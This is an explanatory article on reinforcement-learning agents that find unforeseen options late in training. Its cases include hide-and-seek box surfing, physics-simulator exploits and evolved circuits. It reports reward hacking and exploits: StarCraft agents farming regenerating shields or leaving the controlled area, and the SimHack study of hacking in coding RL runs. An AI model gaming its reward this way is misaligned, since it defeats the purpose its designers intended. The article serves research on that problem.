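# Reinforcement-learning agents that find unforeseen options late in training

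## What it means for an agent to find an unforeseen option

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Agents sometimes find behaviour that their designers did not know the task allowed, and sometimes they find it only after seeming to have settled for a long time. The usual example is box surfing, described in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Simulated agents played hide-and-seek against each other, and after 380 million games the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground. The researchers had believed that an earlier strategy would be the last.

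Cases like this raise two questions. How can an agent go so long without using an option that was available from the first game, and then start using it? And do such discoveries tend to come late and all at once, or do people mostly remember the ones that did?

### The learning loop

At every step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a single number called the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The environment consists of the surroundings and the code that computes the reward. An episode is one run of the task, from its starting state to its end.

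The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the term for anything from a lookup table to an explicit search, but in modern work the policy is usually a neural network. The agent draws its actions at random from these probabilities, so it occasionally takes an unlikely one. If more reward follows than usual, the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make that action more likely. This random variation is the simplest form of exploration, but each time the agent tries an untested action, it passes up one that already earns reward. The policy also determines which experiences the agent learns from, so the agent gets almost no data on whether an action with a probability close to zero is good or bad.

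Reward often arrives long after the action that earned it, so many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definition. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on from some moment onward, its return from that moment is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies fifteen steps ahead counts for 0.86. The value of a situation is the average return that the agent would get by starting there and carrying on with its current policy.

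Some agents also have a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen after a given action. Methods that use one are called model-based, while model-free methods rely on trial and error alone. A world model lets an agent assess an action before trying it. This can speed up a discovery if the model correctly predicts that an odd manoeuvre would work, or prevent one if the model wrongly predicts that it would fail. A model-free agent can discover the manoeuvre only by happening to try it. The hide-and-seek agents were model-free. They had a policy network and a second network, the critic, that estimated future reward.

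### What an environment permits

Designers build an environment with certain ways of playing in mind, and they leave out much that a human player would take for granted. As Dharna and colleagues stress, only the rules written into the software constrain the agent. Designers also cannot find every gap by reading their code. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) cite a well-known result in theoretical computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. They write about evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidate solutions through variation and selection, but the point applies equally to the simulators in which reinforcement-learning agents train.

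In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book, the psychologist James Gibson used "affordance", a word he coined, to mean what the environment offers an animal. An affordance depends on the animal's body as well as its surroundings. A rigid, level surface affords sitting if it is at knee height, which is lower for a child than for an adult, and the surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a heavy animal. Gibson held that an affordance exists whether or not the animal perceives it. He also allowed that nature may contain niches, meaning sets of affordances, that no species has yet occupied.

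For an artificial agent, an affordance is something the environment lets it do, given its actions and the body its code gives it. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) formally defines affordances as the pairs of situation and action that achieve an intended result. Box surfing was an affordance of the hide-and-seek world from the first game, long before any agent used it.

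### Three separate conditions

Accounts of surprising agents often conflate three conditions. An option is unforeseen if the designers did not expect it, and unrepresented if the agent's policy, value estimates or world model did not yet capture it. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the purpose the reward was meant to serve. Each of these conditions can hold without the others.

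In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Its Move 37 in the second game put a stone on the fifth line, in a kind of move that Go players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Marc Lanctot, who helped build the program, told Dharna and colleagues that everyone watching with him in DeepMind's London office knew something unexpected had happened, and that many of them could not explain it. But AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, and the move helped it win. The agent also had the option available at that moment, since it played the move because its own calculations ranked it above the alternatives.

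In the dungeon game NetHack, the agent lacks an option that the designers know well. The goal is Ascension, which means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. People want agents to do this, but it happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for Ascension would have practically nothing to learn from.

Reward hacking can also occur where everyone expects it and the agent has little to discover. *SimHack* (2026) covers 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems, with automatic detection of hacking throughout. It examines predictors of when hacking will take hold, including the model's propensity to hack before training. If that propensity is above zero, the option is already foreseen and represented, and training makes it common by rewarding the wrong thing.

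An exploit gains reward through a flaw or omission in either the environment or its scoring, and experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II produced both kinds. When the reward counted damage to enemy units, agents exploited the scoring by letting the enemy's shields regenerate so that they could damage them again. In other runs, without that extra reward, agents learned to walk out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle competently. The score still rewarded success in battle, but the environment let agents leave the controlled area. Box surfing is similar to this second case, because finding the hiders was the object of the game and the physics let the seekers do it in an unplanned way. Whether box surfing counts as reward hacking depends on whether the purpose was to win by any means or only by plausible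 ones.

### Where an option can be missing

An unrepresented option can be missing from several parts of an agent, and what has to change before the agent uses it differs accordingly.

In the simplest case, the policy almost never tries the option. Suppose an option takes five particular actions in a row, and the policy gives each a probability of one in a hundred. The sequence comes up about once in ten billion tries. The agent therefore hardly ever gets the experience that would reinforce the option, even if it has learned nothing that counts against it.

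The value function may also assign no credit to the steps that lead to an unforeseen option, even when its estimates are perfectly accurate, because value means expected return under the current policy. The value of standing on a box depends on what the agent would do next, so an agent that has never surfed on one would gain nothing by it. The position's value rises once the policy begins to use it, but until then training does little to steer the agent toward it. A model-free agent usually breaks this circle through a lucky run of exploratory actions.

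In a model-based agent, the world model may predict that the option will fail. A standard textbook demonstration places an agent in a small maze where only a long detour leads to the goal, then opens a shortcut after 3,000 steps. The planning agent keeps to the detour because its model still has a wall where the gap now is, and the more it plans, the less likely it is to explore and find the gap. The opposite error tends to get corrected, since an agent that expects a path to exist will try it and find out. Gibson describes human versions of both mistakes. In one experiment, crawling infants patted a sheet of glass that lay over a drop but would not venture onto it, although it would have held them, so they learned nothing more about whether it bears weight. An adult who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway discovers the error at once.

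An agent may also be unable to learn an option because its inputs do not distinguish the situations where the option works from those where it fails. *Reinforcement Learning* uses the term perceptual aliasing for situations that look alike to the agent but may call for different actions, such as identical images of doors in different places. If an option works at just one of those doors, a policy that receives only the current image cannot learn to reserve it for that door. An agent that remembers earlier observations can sometimes tell the places apart. Without memory, further training on the same inputs will not help. The hide-and-seek agents had no obvious handicap of this sort, since their inputs included the positions and velocities of objects in view.

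An option that needs an action the agent does not have is not an affordance for that agent, and there is nothing for the agent to represent.

An agent can have more than one of these gaps at once, and records of behaviour alone are not enough to tell them apart. Baker and colleagues tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked in place. These statistics show when a policy changed, but not what value the critic assigned to standing on a box in the millions of games before the change.

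### Late and abrupt

Judging whether a discovery came late requires knowing when it happened. The onset of a behaviour is the training step at which its frequency first exceeds a stated threshold, such as half of all attempts.

"Late" can mean late relative to total training. An onset at step 900 of a 1,000-step run comes 90 per cent of the way through. But this measure depends on when the researchers stopped. If they had trained ten times as long, the same onset would have come at 9 per cent. "Late" can also mean long after the start of an apparent plateau, a stretch in which the agent no longer seemed to change. This sense is closer to what worries people about such cases, because a plateau is when a designer is most likely to conclude that training has finished. But whether training appears to have reached a plateau depends on which quantity is plotted. Baker and colleagues caution that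 a team's reward need not change when it discovers a new skill, so behaviour can still be shifting while the reward curve is flat.

How abrupt a change looks depends on how often the researchers measure. If a behaviour takes 2,000 steps to go from rare to routine, it looks gradual when they check every 100 steps and instantaneous when they check every 5,000. The scale of the graph matters too. A behaviour that starts at one attempt in a million and doubles in frequency at regular intervals needs about nineteen doublings to reach half of all attempts. For the first thirteen it stays below one in a hundred, where a casual observer would probably miss it, so an apparently sudden appearance may be the visible end of steady growth. Averaging can also hide real jumps, because the mean of several runs that each jump at a different time climbs fairly smoothly.

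Repeated, controlled runs give the best evidence on timing. *SimHack* records behaviour step by step in all 325 of its runs and reports that onset depends on the training recipe and chance as well as on the model's initial propensity to hack. However, its researchers were looking for hacking, so the runs show when an expected kind of behaviour began and provide less evidence about options that nobody foresaw. Ordinary training curves sometimes show when a real surprise occurred, but they come from far fewer repetitions. The hide-and-seek curves, for example, come from three runs.

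Much of the rest is anecdote. Lehman and colleagues called for stories and printed 32 selected from 90 submissions. Dharna and colleagues present 26, of which 16 are new first-hand accounts. Such stories are decent evidence that a behaviour occurred and surprised the people who saw it, but they cannot show how often agents find unforeseen options, because the collections include only surprising cases. The stories also seldom give the training step at which the behaviour began.

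## Hide-and-seek: the best-recorded case

In the hide-and-seek experiment, a team at OpenAI wanted to see whether competition alone would drive agents to use tools. Unlike in most such cases, the team published training curves, a full list of settings, a series of comparison runs and open-source code for the environment.

### The game

The agents play in MuJoCo, a physics engine that simulates how bodies move and collide. Each episode puts one to three hiders and one to three seekers into an arena with three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps and a random layout of fixed walls and rooms. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, called the preparation phase, no agent earns any reward and the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to get away or rearrange the arena.

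After that, each hider gets +1 at every step if the whole team is hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any hider, and the seekers get the reverse. Agents also lose 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square. No part of the reward concerns boxes or ramps, so moving one raises an agent's reward only if it changes who can see whom.

Each agent is a sphere that can move, grab objects and lock them in place, in any combination. It moves by pushing itself along the floor or turning. It can grab only the nearest object, which stays bound to it until the agent lets go. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent observes other agents and objects only when they are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it, but its 30 range sensors measure distances on all sides.

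### How the agents learned

The agents trained by self-play. Both teams learned by playing each other, so each team's opponents improved along with it. All the agents shared one policy network. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network, the same six stages of strategy appeared but took more episodes.

The learning algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method that limits how far the policy can shift in one update. The set-up encouraged agents to try odd things only through a small bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the AI firm Nnaisense, said in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* that he saw "no groundbreaking methods" in the work.

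To judge whether an action turned out better than expected, the algorithm relies on the critic. At each step it computes an error

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

where r is the reward, V is the critic's estimate and γ is the discount factor. The credit for an action is the sum of the errors from that step onward, and an error l steps later has the weight (γλ)ˡ. The team set γ to 0.998 and λ, a second constant that makes later errors count for less, to 0.95. With these settings the weight halves about every 13 steps, and something that happens 50 steps later counts for only 7 per cent.

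A long manoeuvre is therefore hard to learn from its final result alone. If a seeker drags a box toward a ramp and spots a hider 50 steps later, the dragging gets little direct credit for the sighting. Most of its credit has to come through the critic, which must first learn to predict more reward when a box is beside a ramp.

The quality of the critic affected how far the agents progressed. During training, Baker and colleagues let it see the whole arena, including everything hidden from the agent. In a comparison run with the same computing budget, they restricted it to what the agent could see, and the agents never got past the third stage. The restricted critic may have estimated the value of intermediate steps too poorly, although the experiment did not test that explanation directly.

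### Six stages

The hiders first learned to run away and the seekers to chase them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build forts during the preparation phase by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in. Within 10 million more, the hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building their forts.

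That brought the total to about 110 million episodes, and the team thought the progression had ended. According to Quanta Magazine, none of the first four strategies had surprised the researchers. With the ramps locked, the seekers seemed to have no tool left.

Seekers began box surfing after 380 million episodes. In one example from Baker and colleagues, a lone hider locks both ramps and shuts itself into a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. The seeker drags an unlocked square box next to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp onto the box, rides it to the edge of the fort and jumps inside. The hiders eventually learned to lock the spare boxes too before building, and Quanta Magazine puts this sixth stage at 458 million episodes.

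Baker and colleagues call such a progression an autocurriculum, a term they take from Joel Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. In an autocurriculum, competing agents create a sequence of new challenges for each other by improving. For example, a seeker has little use for a ramp until the hiders have a fort, and hiders have no reason to lock ramps until seekers climb them.

The same reasoning applies to surfing. While seekers could take a ramp straight to the fort, riding a box there was just a longer route. Surfing became clearly worthwhile only after the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Counted from then, the seekers took about 270 million episodes to start surfing, rather than 380 million. This is an inference from the order of events. A direct test would be to freeze the hiders' policy at the fourth stage and train only the seekers, but Baker and colleagues report no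 such run.

The episode counts are also less exact than they look. Baker and colleagues give 110 million episodes for ramp defence in their account of the stages, but elsewhere in the paper they write that their default model needed 132.3 million, or 34 hours of training, which is about a fifth more. They do not explain the difference or state how common a behaviour must be before its stage counts as begun. At the default model's pace, ramp defence and surfing would have been about three days apart.

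### Why a box can carry a seeker

A person standing on a crate cannot glide across the room by pushing on it. The crate pushes back on the person's feet with equal and opposite force, so the two forces cancel for person and crate together. To move both, the person would have to push against something else, such as the floor with a pole.

The simulated agents' movement action applies a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent is on the ground. No other object in the arena receives an opposite force, so the action works like a push from outside. On the floor, this shortcut is harmless and saves the designers from simulating legs.

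The grab action turns the shortcut into a means of transport. A seeker standing on a box can grab the box beneath it, and the two then move as one body. If F is the force of the movement action, f the friction between box and floor, and a the resulting acceleration, then roughly

(mass of agent + mass of box) × a = F − f

and the box slides whenever F is larger than f. For the person on the crate, F would be zero.

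The seeker still needed a ramp to get on top of a box, because the boxes were too high to climb without one, according to Quanta Magazine. Ramp defence did not prevent this, because seekers could still climb a locked ramp even though they couldn't move it. The hiders had locked the ramps at the edge of the arena but left spare boxes unlocked, so a seeker could bring a box to a ramp.

All of this was possible in the first episode. In its post about the experiment, OpenAI wrote that the agents had found strategies "we did not know our environment supported". Dharna and colleagues describe surfing as a bug in the physics simulator, but they also quote OpenAI's explanation, which traces it to the way agents apply force to themselves. OpenAI chose this design when it built the agents, and the engine simulated the consequences, so the flaw was in the design rather than in the engine's calculations,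 as it would be if the engine computed a collision wrongly.

### The other exploits

The agents did find errors of that second kind. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the arena at just the correct angle, which sent them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the correct angle, according to captions from OpenAI's post that Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduced at the time.

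Another exploit appeared in early versions of the environment, which had no boundary. Hiders picked up something to hide behind and ran away with it for the rest of the game. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would then always win, while according to the captions at Packt Hub, hiders ran away like this only "in rare cases". Both may be true if hiders discovered the trick in few training runs but had no reason to give it up once they had. The designers put walls around the play area and added the penalty for leaving it.

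The published accounts establish that these three exploits happened and describe how, but they don't give the point in training when each one appeared, so any of them could have come early or late.

The remaining case has timings and involves no fault in the physics. In a variant called the food protection game, two seekers score by collecting 50 food pellets scattered over the middle of the arena, and three hiders lose whatever the seekers gain. The hiders have seven elongated boxes and 100 steps to prepare. During those steps the seekers cannot move on their own, but other agents can push them. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes, a result the team called "completely surprising".

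The trap emerged after around 70 billion samples. If a sample is one step of one game, that is 350 million episodes of 200 steps, close to the figure for box surfing. In this original version, hiders received a small penalty for coming too close to the outer wall, but only after the preparation phase. When the researchers removed the penalty, the trap appeared after 35 billion samples. When they applied it throughout the episode, the trap took 140 billion samples to appear, and the hiders learned to stay near the middle and push the seekers away with a box held in front of them.

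One minor term in the reward therefore changed the time to discovery by a factor of four. The trap was possible in all three versions, but the penalty changed how much reward hiders lost by going near the corners where it works. Baker and colleagues give one figure for each version and don't report how much runs varied, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

In another variant, a behaviour that the designers wanted was similarly sensitive, in this case to the size of a central square where food appeared at changing places. Hiders could eat the food only while the whole team was out of sight, so the best strategy was to build a fort around the entire square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to do this after about 45 billion samples. When the sides were a sixth as long, they needed 15 billion. When the sides were a quarter as long, the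 hiders built only a small fort to protect themselves and ignored the food.

### What the progression depended on

Baker and colleagues ran most of their comparisons only as far as the fourth stage. These comparisons therefore show what helps agents learn to use ramps and defend against them, but give only indirect evidence about surfing.

Progress depended heavily on how much experience went into each update. The default batch held 64,000 short sequences of ten steps each. Halving it to 32,000 hardly changed the number of episodes needed to reach ramp defence. At 16,000 and 8,000, Baker and colleagues write that training "never converged", while OpenAI says only that these runs did not reach the fourth stage in the episodes they were allotted. OpenAI's wording is safer, because the agents might have reached that stage with more training. In the default run, seekers had not yet learned to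 surf at 300 million episodes, but they did later.

Larger networks also learned from fewer episodes. VentureBeat's *OpenAI and DeepMind teach AI to work as a team* reports that increasing the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) from 0.5 million to 5.8 million made learning 2.2 times as efficient. Giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock, or changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, could greatly increase the experience the agents needed.

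The team also tested how far the progression depended on variety between episodes. They made the environment less random in several ways and counted the stages that appeared:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
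| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

In the table, stages disappear only when the walls are removed, which is a narrower finding than Baker and colleagues' conclusion that less randomness leads to fewer stages. As long as the walls stayed random, all six stages appeared even when the team sizes and the number and shape of the boxes were fixed, and even with one agent on each side. Removing the walls reduces variety, but it also makes forts harder to build. A hider with an interior wall to build against needs fewer boxes, and a lone hider in an open arena may not have time to build a fort. In two of the settings without walls, hiders ran about with a box as a moving shield. With no forts to get into, seekers had no reason to learn to use ramps, let alone to surf.

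The researchers also tested whether agents would discover the same uses of objects out of curiosity, with no opponent to beat. They used count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in before. The reward was 0.1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits. The result depended on which features of the world were counted. When the researchers counted only the positions of boxes on the floor, the agent moved around and shifted boxes a great deal. It moved the boxes less when they also counted the boxes' rotation and velocity, or when they counted everything that a hide-and-seek agent observes.

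The likely reason is that a detailed description makes almost any situation count as new. The researchers divided each measurement into 30 bins, so two coordinates for one box give 900 combinations, and each further measurement multiplies that number by 30. An agent can then collect its novelty reward through trivial changes, without moving a box across the arena. Random network distillation, a curiosity method designed for detailed observations, did only slightly better on the full description.

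Agents that were curious only about box positions did move boxes, but a person had first decided that their curiosity should focus on box positions. In hide-and-seek, competing against an opponent gave agents that guidance, because some uses of boxes earned reward. The comparison measures how far agents and boxes moved, so it does not show whether a curious agent ever rode a box.

### Later attempts at the same game

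Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, later used hide-and-seek to test a system for running reinforcement learning on thousands of processors. They copied the original environment settings, network and PPO settings, and their agents went through running and chasing, locking boxes, using ramps and locking ramps. The agents reached ramp locking up to five times faster than the original agents, measured in hours of training. In an arena twice the size, training with the same computing resources took almost twice as long.

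This is good evidence that the first four stages are a repeatable product of the game and the algorithm. It provides no evidence about surfing, because Mei and colleagues describe the progression as having four stages and measure speed by the time to reach ramp locking.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, used a smaller version of the game with one room, one box and one ramp. Normally each episode starts from a random layout, so agents reach the interesting situations only when they happen to play their way there. Chen and colleagues instead started most episodes from situations stored during earlier play, favouring those where the critic's estimates were changing quickly or where two critics' estimates differed. During the ramp stage, for instance, many episodes began with the seeker close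 to the walls, where it was likely to use the ramp.

The agents went through the same four stages with half the experience. Chen and colleagues used the same rules, reward and PPO-based algorithm in both runs. Much of the usual delay must therefore come from how rarely agents reach situations where they can learn the next step. Surfing needs a locked ramp, a loose box beside it and a seeker on top, and this combination may have been rare in ordinary play. Restarting episodes from such positions would test this directly. The small version is unsuitable for that test because its last stage is ramp defence, and Chen and colleagues treat its optimal strategies as already known.

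How long agents take to discover tool use also depends on what they have learned before training begins. *AgentGarten* (2026) revisits hide-and-seek with agents built on foundation models, large models that have already learned about objects, tools and geometry from web data. These agents receive first-person images, act by writing short programs and keep a file of skills from one round to the next. They quickly learn to use tools effectively, whereas the 2019 agents began with random networks and had to learn even how objects move. The original experiment therefore took hundreds of millions of episodes partly because its agents started with no prior knowledge. The new agents also perceive and act differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of prior knowledge.

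### Rare for a long time, or first tried late?

There are two possible explanations for why box riding took 380 million episodes to spread. Seekers may have ridden boxes occasionally throughout that time but learned from it too slowly for anyone to notice the habit growing. Or they may not have completed a useful ride until shortly before the behaviour spread, in which case the delay was in finding the option rather than learning from it.

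The reward curves are not enough to decide between them, because a team's reward can stay level or even move the wrong way during a discovery. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to defend against surfing, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

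Forts and ramp defence show clearly in the statistics on moved and locked objects, but surfing appears only as a slight increase in box movement after the preparation phase. That statistic records the largest distance any box moved, so it doesn't distinguish a seeker riding a box from one dragging it across the floor. A ride in one game in a thousand would not have visibly changed the average.

A more telling measurement would be to count, at regular points in training, the steps in which a seeker is on top of a moving box that it has grabbed. This would show whether seekers rode boxes at a low rate for 270 million episodes or did not ride them at all until near the end. Baker and colleagues do not report such a count, though it would have been simple to make because the simulator tracks the position of every body.

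The researchers ran tests that bear on another possible explanation, that surfing appeared late because the agents first had to get better at handling objects in general. They took policies from each of the six stages and trained them further on new tasks. In tasks that required memory and navigation, policies from later stages tended to do better. In building tasks, policies from the first stage, before any use of tools, did about as well as the rest. This is some evidence against the explanation. But the researchers suspect that the agents' skills were so entangled with the original game that they transferred poorly, in which case the tests could have missed real improvement.

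It is also uncertain when each stage began, because there were only three runs. Baker and colleagues plot each run separately, but their text gives a single episode count for each stage, with no range. Three runs are enough to show that surfing was not a one-off accident, but they provide little evidence about how widely its onset varies or how often a run of this length would miss it.

The same limits apply to whether surf defence was the last stage. Baker and colleagues write that the game's possibilities are bounded and that agents will probably not go beyond six stages, though they had earlier thought the same about four. Their published curves stop at 500 million episodes, about 42 million after the point at which Quanta Magazine places surf defence. The seekers had taken more than six times that long to find their way past the locked ramps.

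## Physics exploits in simulated and real machines

The hide-and-seek agents could surf because their designers let them push themselves along in mid-air. Other simulated bodies have gained speed or height from errors in the simulation itself. A physics engine computes motion approximately, in short time steps, and handles collisions with methods that suit ordinary movement. When these calculations go wrong, a simulated machine can gain energy that a real one would have to get from a battery, a spring or a fall. If the score rewards speed, any behaviour that triggers such an error will score well.

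### Energy from errors

In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. Lehman and colleagues recount that some creatures he bred for swimming reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. Sims's simulator used Euler's method, the simplest way to step through time. The method calculates the forces at the start of each step and applies them unchanged until the end.

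Lehman and colleagues do not specify which force went wrong, but drag shows how such an error can arise. Water slows a moving part with a force that grows with the square of its speed. If v is the speed, m the mass, h the length of a time step and c a constant that depends on the part's size and shape, Euler's method gives

new v = v − (hc/m)v²

Suppose hc/m is 1 second per metre, which is about right for a one-centimetre cube as dense as water, simulated at fifty steps per second. If the cube is moving at 0.1 metres per second, the formula slows it to 0.09, very close to the correct 0.091. At 3 metres per second, the correct answer is 0.75, but the formula gives −6, so the cube moves backwards at twice its original speed and with four times the energy. This happens because the simulator applies the initial drag force for the whole step, whereas real drag weakens as the cube slows.

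The error is large only for light, fast-moving parts, such as small ones that twitch. Because these parts are attached to a body, the false push moves the whole creature. The error is negligible in ordinary swimming, so a designer who tests the simulator only on that will not see it.

Simulated contacts can also add energy, because a body may sink into the ground between time steps. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from small cells, in a simulator that saved computing time by adjusting the length of its steps. The more cells a robot had, the shorter the steps. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, so the simulator used long steps. During a long step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

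If the corrective force acts like a spring of stiffness k, growing in proportion to the depth d, it gives the cell energy of ½kd² as it pushes the cell out. On a real springy floor, the cell would have lost that much energy on the way in, but here it sank between two checks and lost none. A cell falling at speed v can sink up to vh in a time step of length h before the engine responds, so a step ten times as long can yield a hundred times the energy. Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum size of the robots and changed the formula for the time step.

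Shorter steps would shrink both errors but would not remove programming mistakes. Sims's jumping creatures evolved to knock the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, which made the collision code throw them into the air. In the video game NERO, evolved robots learned to wiggle up vertical walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game's engine.

### Gaits without feet

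Some surprising movements obey the laws of physics. When Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly over land, he scored their average velocity over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some added a somersault to keep moving. A real tower would also pick up speed as it fell, so the flaw was in the scoring. Sims fixed it by giving each creature time to settle before measuring its velocity.

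Designers of simulated humanoids often handle falls by ending the episode when the torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues explain that this saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without the rule, a robot might walk well for ten seconds and then thrash on the floor, wasting energy, and the resulting penalties would count against its earlier good steps. But the rule also excludes any effective gait that keeps the torso low.

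Such rules do not determine how the agent will move. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), researchers trained humanoids under two versions of the rule, one based on the head's height above the feet and the other on its height above the ground. Runs with identical settings still produced very different gaits, and some of the differences were unrelated to performance. *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used stopping rules to shape the movement, for instance by ending an episode when the humanoid had both feet on the board. All three policies learned a cautious push, and visual inspection of sample policies showed no previously identified exploit. Such an inspection is useful for checking whether known exploits have returned, but it is weaker evidence that there are no new ones.

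Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) developed an algorithm that looks for many different ways of moving and tested it on simulated walkers in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*. Sumeet Batra and his team wondered what a humanoid would do without the height rule. They told Dharna and colleagues that it fell over at once and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. Each foot touched the ground close to 0 per cent of the time, which the team had assumed was impossible.

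This gait was impossible while the rule was in force, because the episode would have ended before the humanoid could slide anywhere. The team made it possible by removing the rule. The case therefore shows how much behavior a stopping rule can prevent, but it is not an example of an agent taking a long time to find an option that was already available.

A six-legged robot had already done something similar. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a damaged robot to find a new way of walking within two minutes by choosing from a large stock of gaits prepared in simulation. They described each gait by the share of time that each foot spent on the ground, at five levels from 0 to 100 per cent. This gave 15,625 possible combinations for the six feet, and the search found gaits for about 13,000 of them.

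One combination required that none of the robot's six feet touch the ground. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team thought no gait could achieve this until the search produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, so any foot contact during the flip did not count.

Both searches are quality diversity methods, which keep an archive with a separate cell for each kind of behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a policy toward higher reward, so a clumsy first attempt at sliding on the hips would lose out to a competent walk. In an archive, a gait competes only with others in the same cell, so the search keeps the first footless gait that moves at all and can then improve it.

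Cully and colleagues filled their archive by evolution. Batra and colleagues used PPO, the algorithm that trained the hide-and-seek agents, to estimate which changes to a policy would make the walker perform better and which would keep each foot on the ground for longer. Their algorithm mixes these changes in varying proportions to produce new policies, and favours mixtures that fill empty cells or improve on the policies already there. Dharna and colleagues describe it as based on Novelty Search, a method that rewards only being different. Batra's own paper, however, describes a search for both variety and performance, and only the search for performance would push a sliding humanoid to slide fast.

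Batra and colleagues also point out that PPO normally reduces the random variation in an agent's actions as training goes on, so the agent explores less. Other things being equal, a plain PPO agent should become less likely to find a new way of moving by chance the longer it trains. A late discovery then needs something to offset this, such as a changing opponent or a bonus for keeping actions varied, and hide-and-seek had both.

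Quality diversity looks for variety only along the dimensions that its designers choose. Because both teams measured foot contact, their algorithms searched for a gait that used no feet, although the teams did not expect to find one. The algorithms would not have given the same help to a trick that left foot contact unchanged. Within a cell, though, the search can still find an unexpected method. In another experiment from Lehman and colleagues' collection, researchers used the same kind of search to make a robot arm move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. When they disabled the gripper, they expected the arm only to push the box around. The search found a way to strike the box so that it forced the gripper's fingers open and became wedged between them, and the arm could then carry it.

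### Options that no simulator lists

A simulator contains only what its code makes possible, by design or by mistake, while physical hardware also responds to its surroundings. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell (2002) tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, on a physical board where programmable switches connected transistors. Dharna and colleagues recount that Bird and Layzell deliberately left out capacitors, which such a circuit normally needs to keep time, to force evolution to find an unusual solution. The score rewarded any output signal, a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second, and a steady rhythm.

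An evolutionary algorithm produced a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its output frequency fluctuated rapidly. The printed tracks on the board acted as an aerial, and the circuit was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers in the laboratory instead of generating its own wave. It scored well because the test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time.

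The scoring was partly at fault, because a longer test would probably have exposed the circuit. But the researchers could not have found the signal by studying their score and circuit diagram, because it came from machines outside the experiment. Bird and Layzell concluded that evolution in hardware "will potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behavior". A simulation of the same board would have included the switches and transistors, but not radio waves or tracks that could receive them, unless someone had thought to add them.

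A summary of the work in FoAM's *adaptive machines* goes further and claims that only unconstrained physical systems in real surroundings can ever construct novel sensors. "Only" may be too strong, since simulators also contain unintended options. But those options come from code that someone can inspect and correct, while nobody has a complete list of the physical influences in a laboratory.

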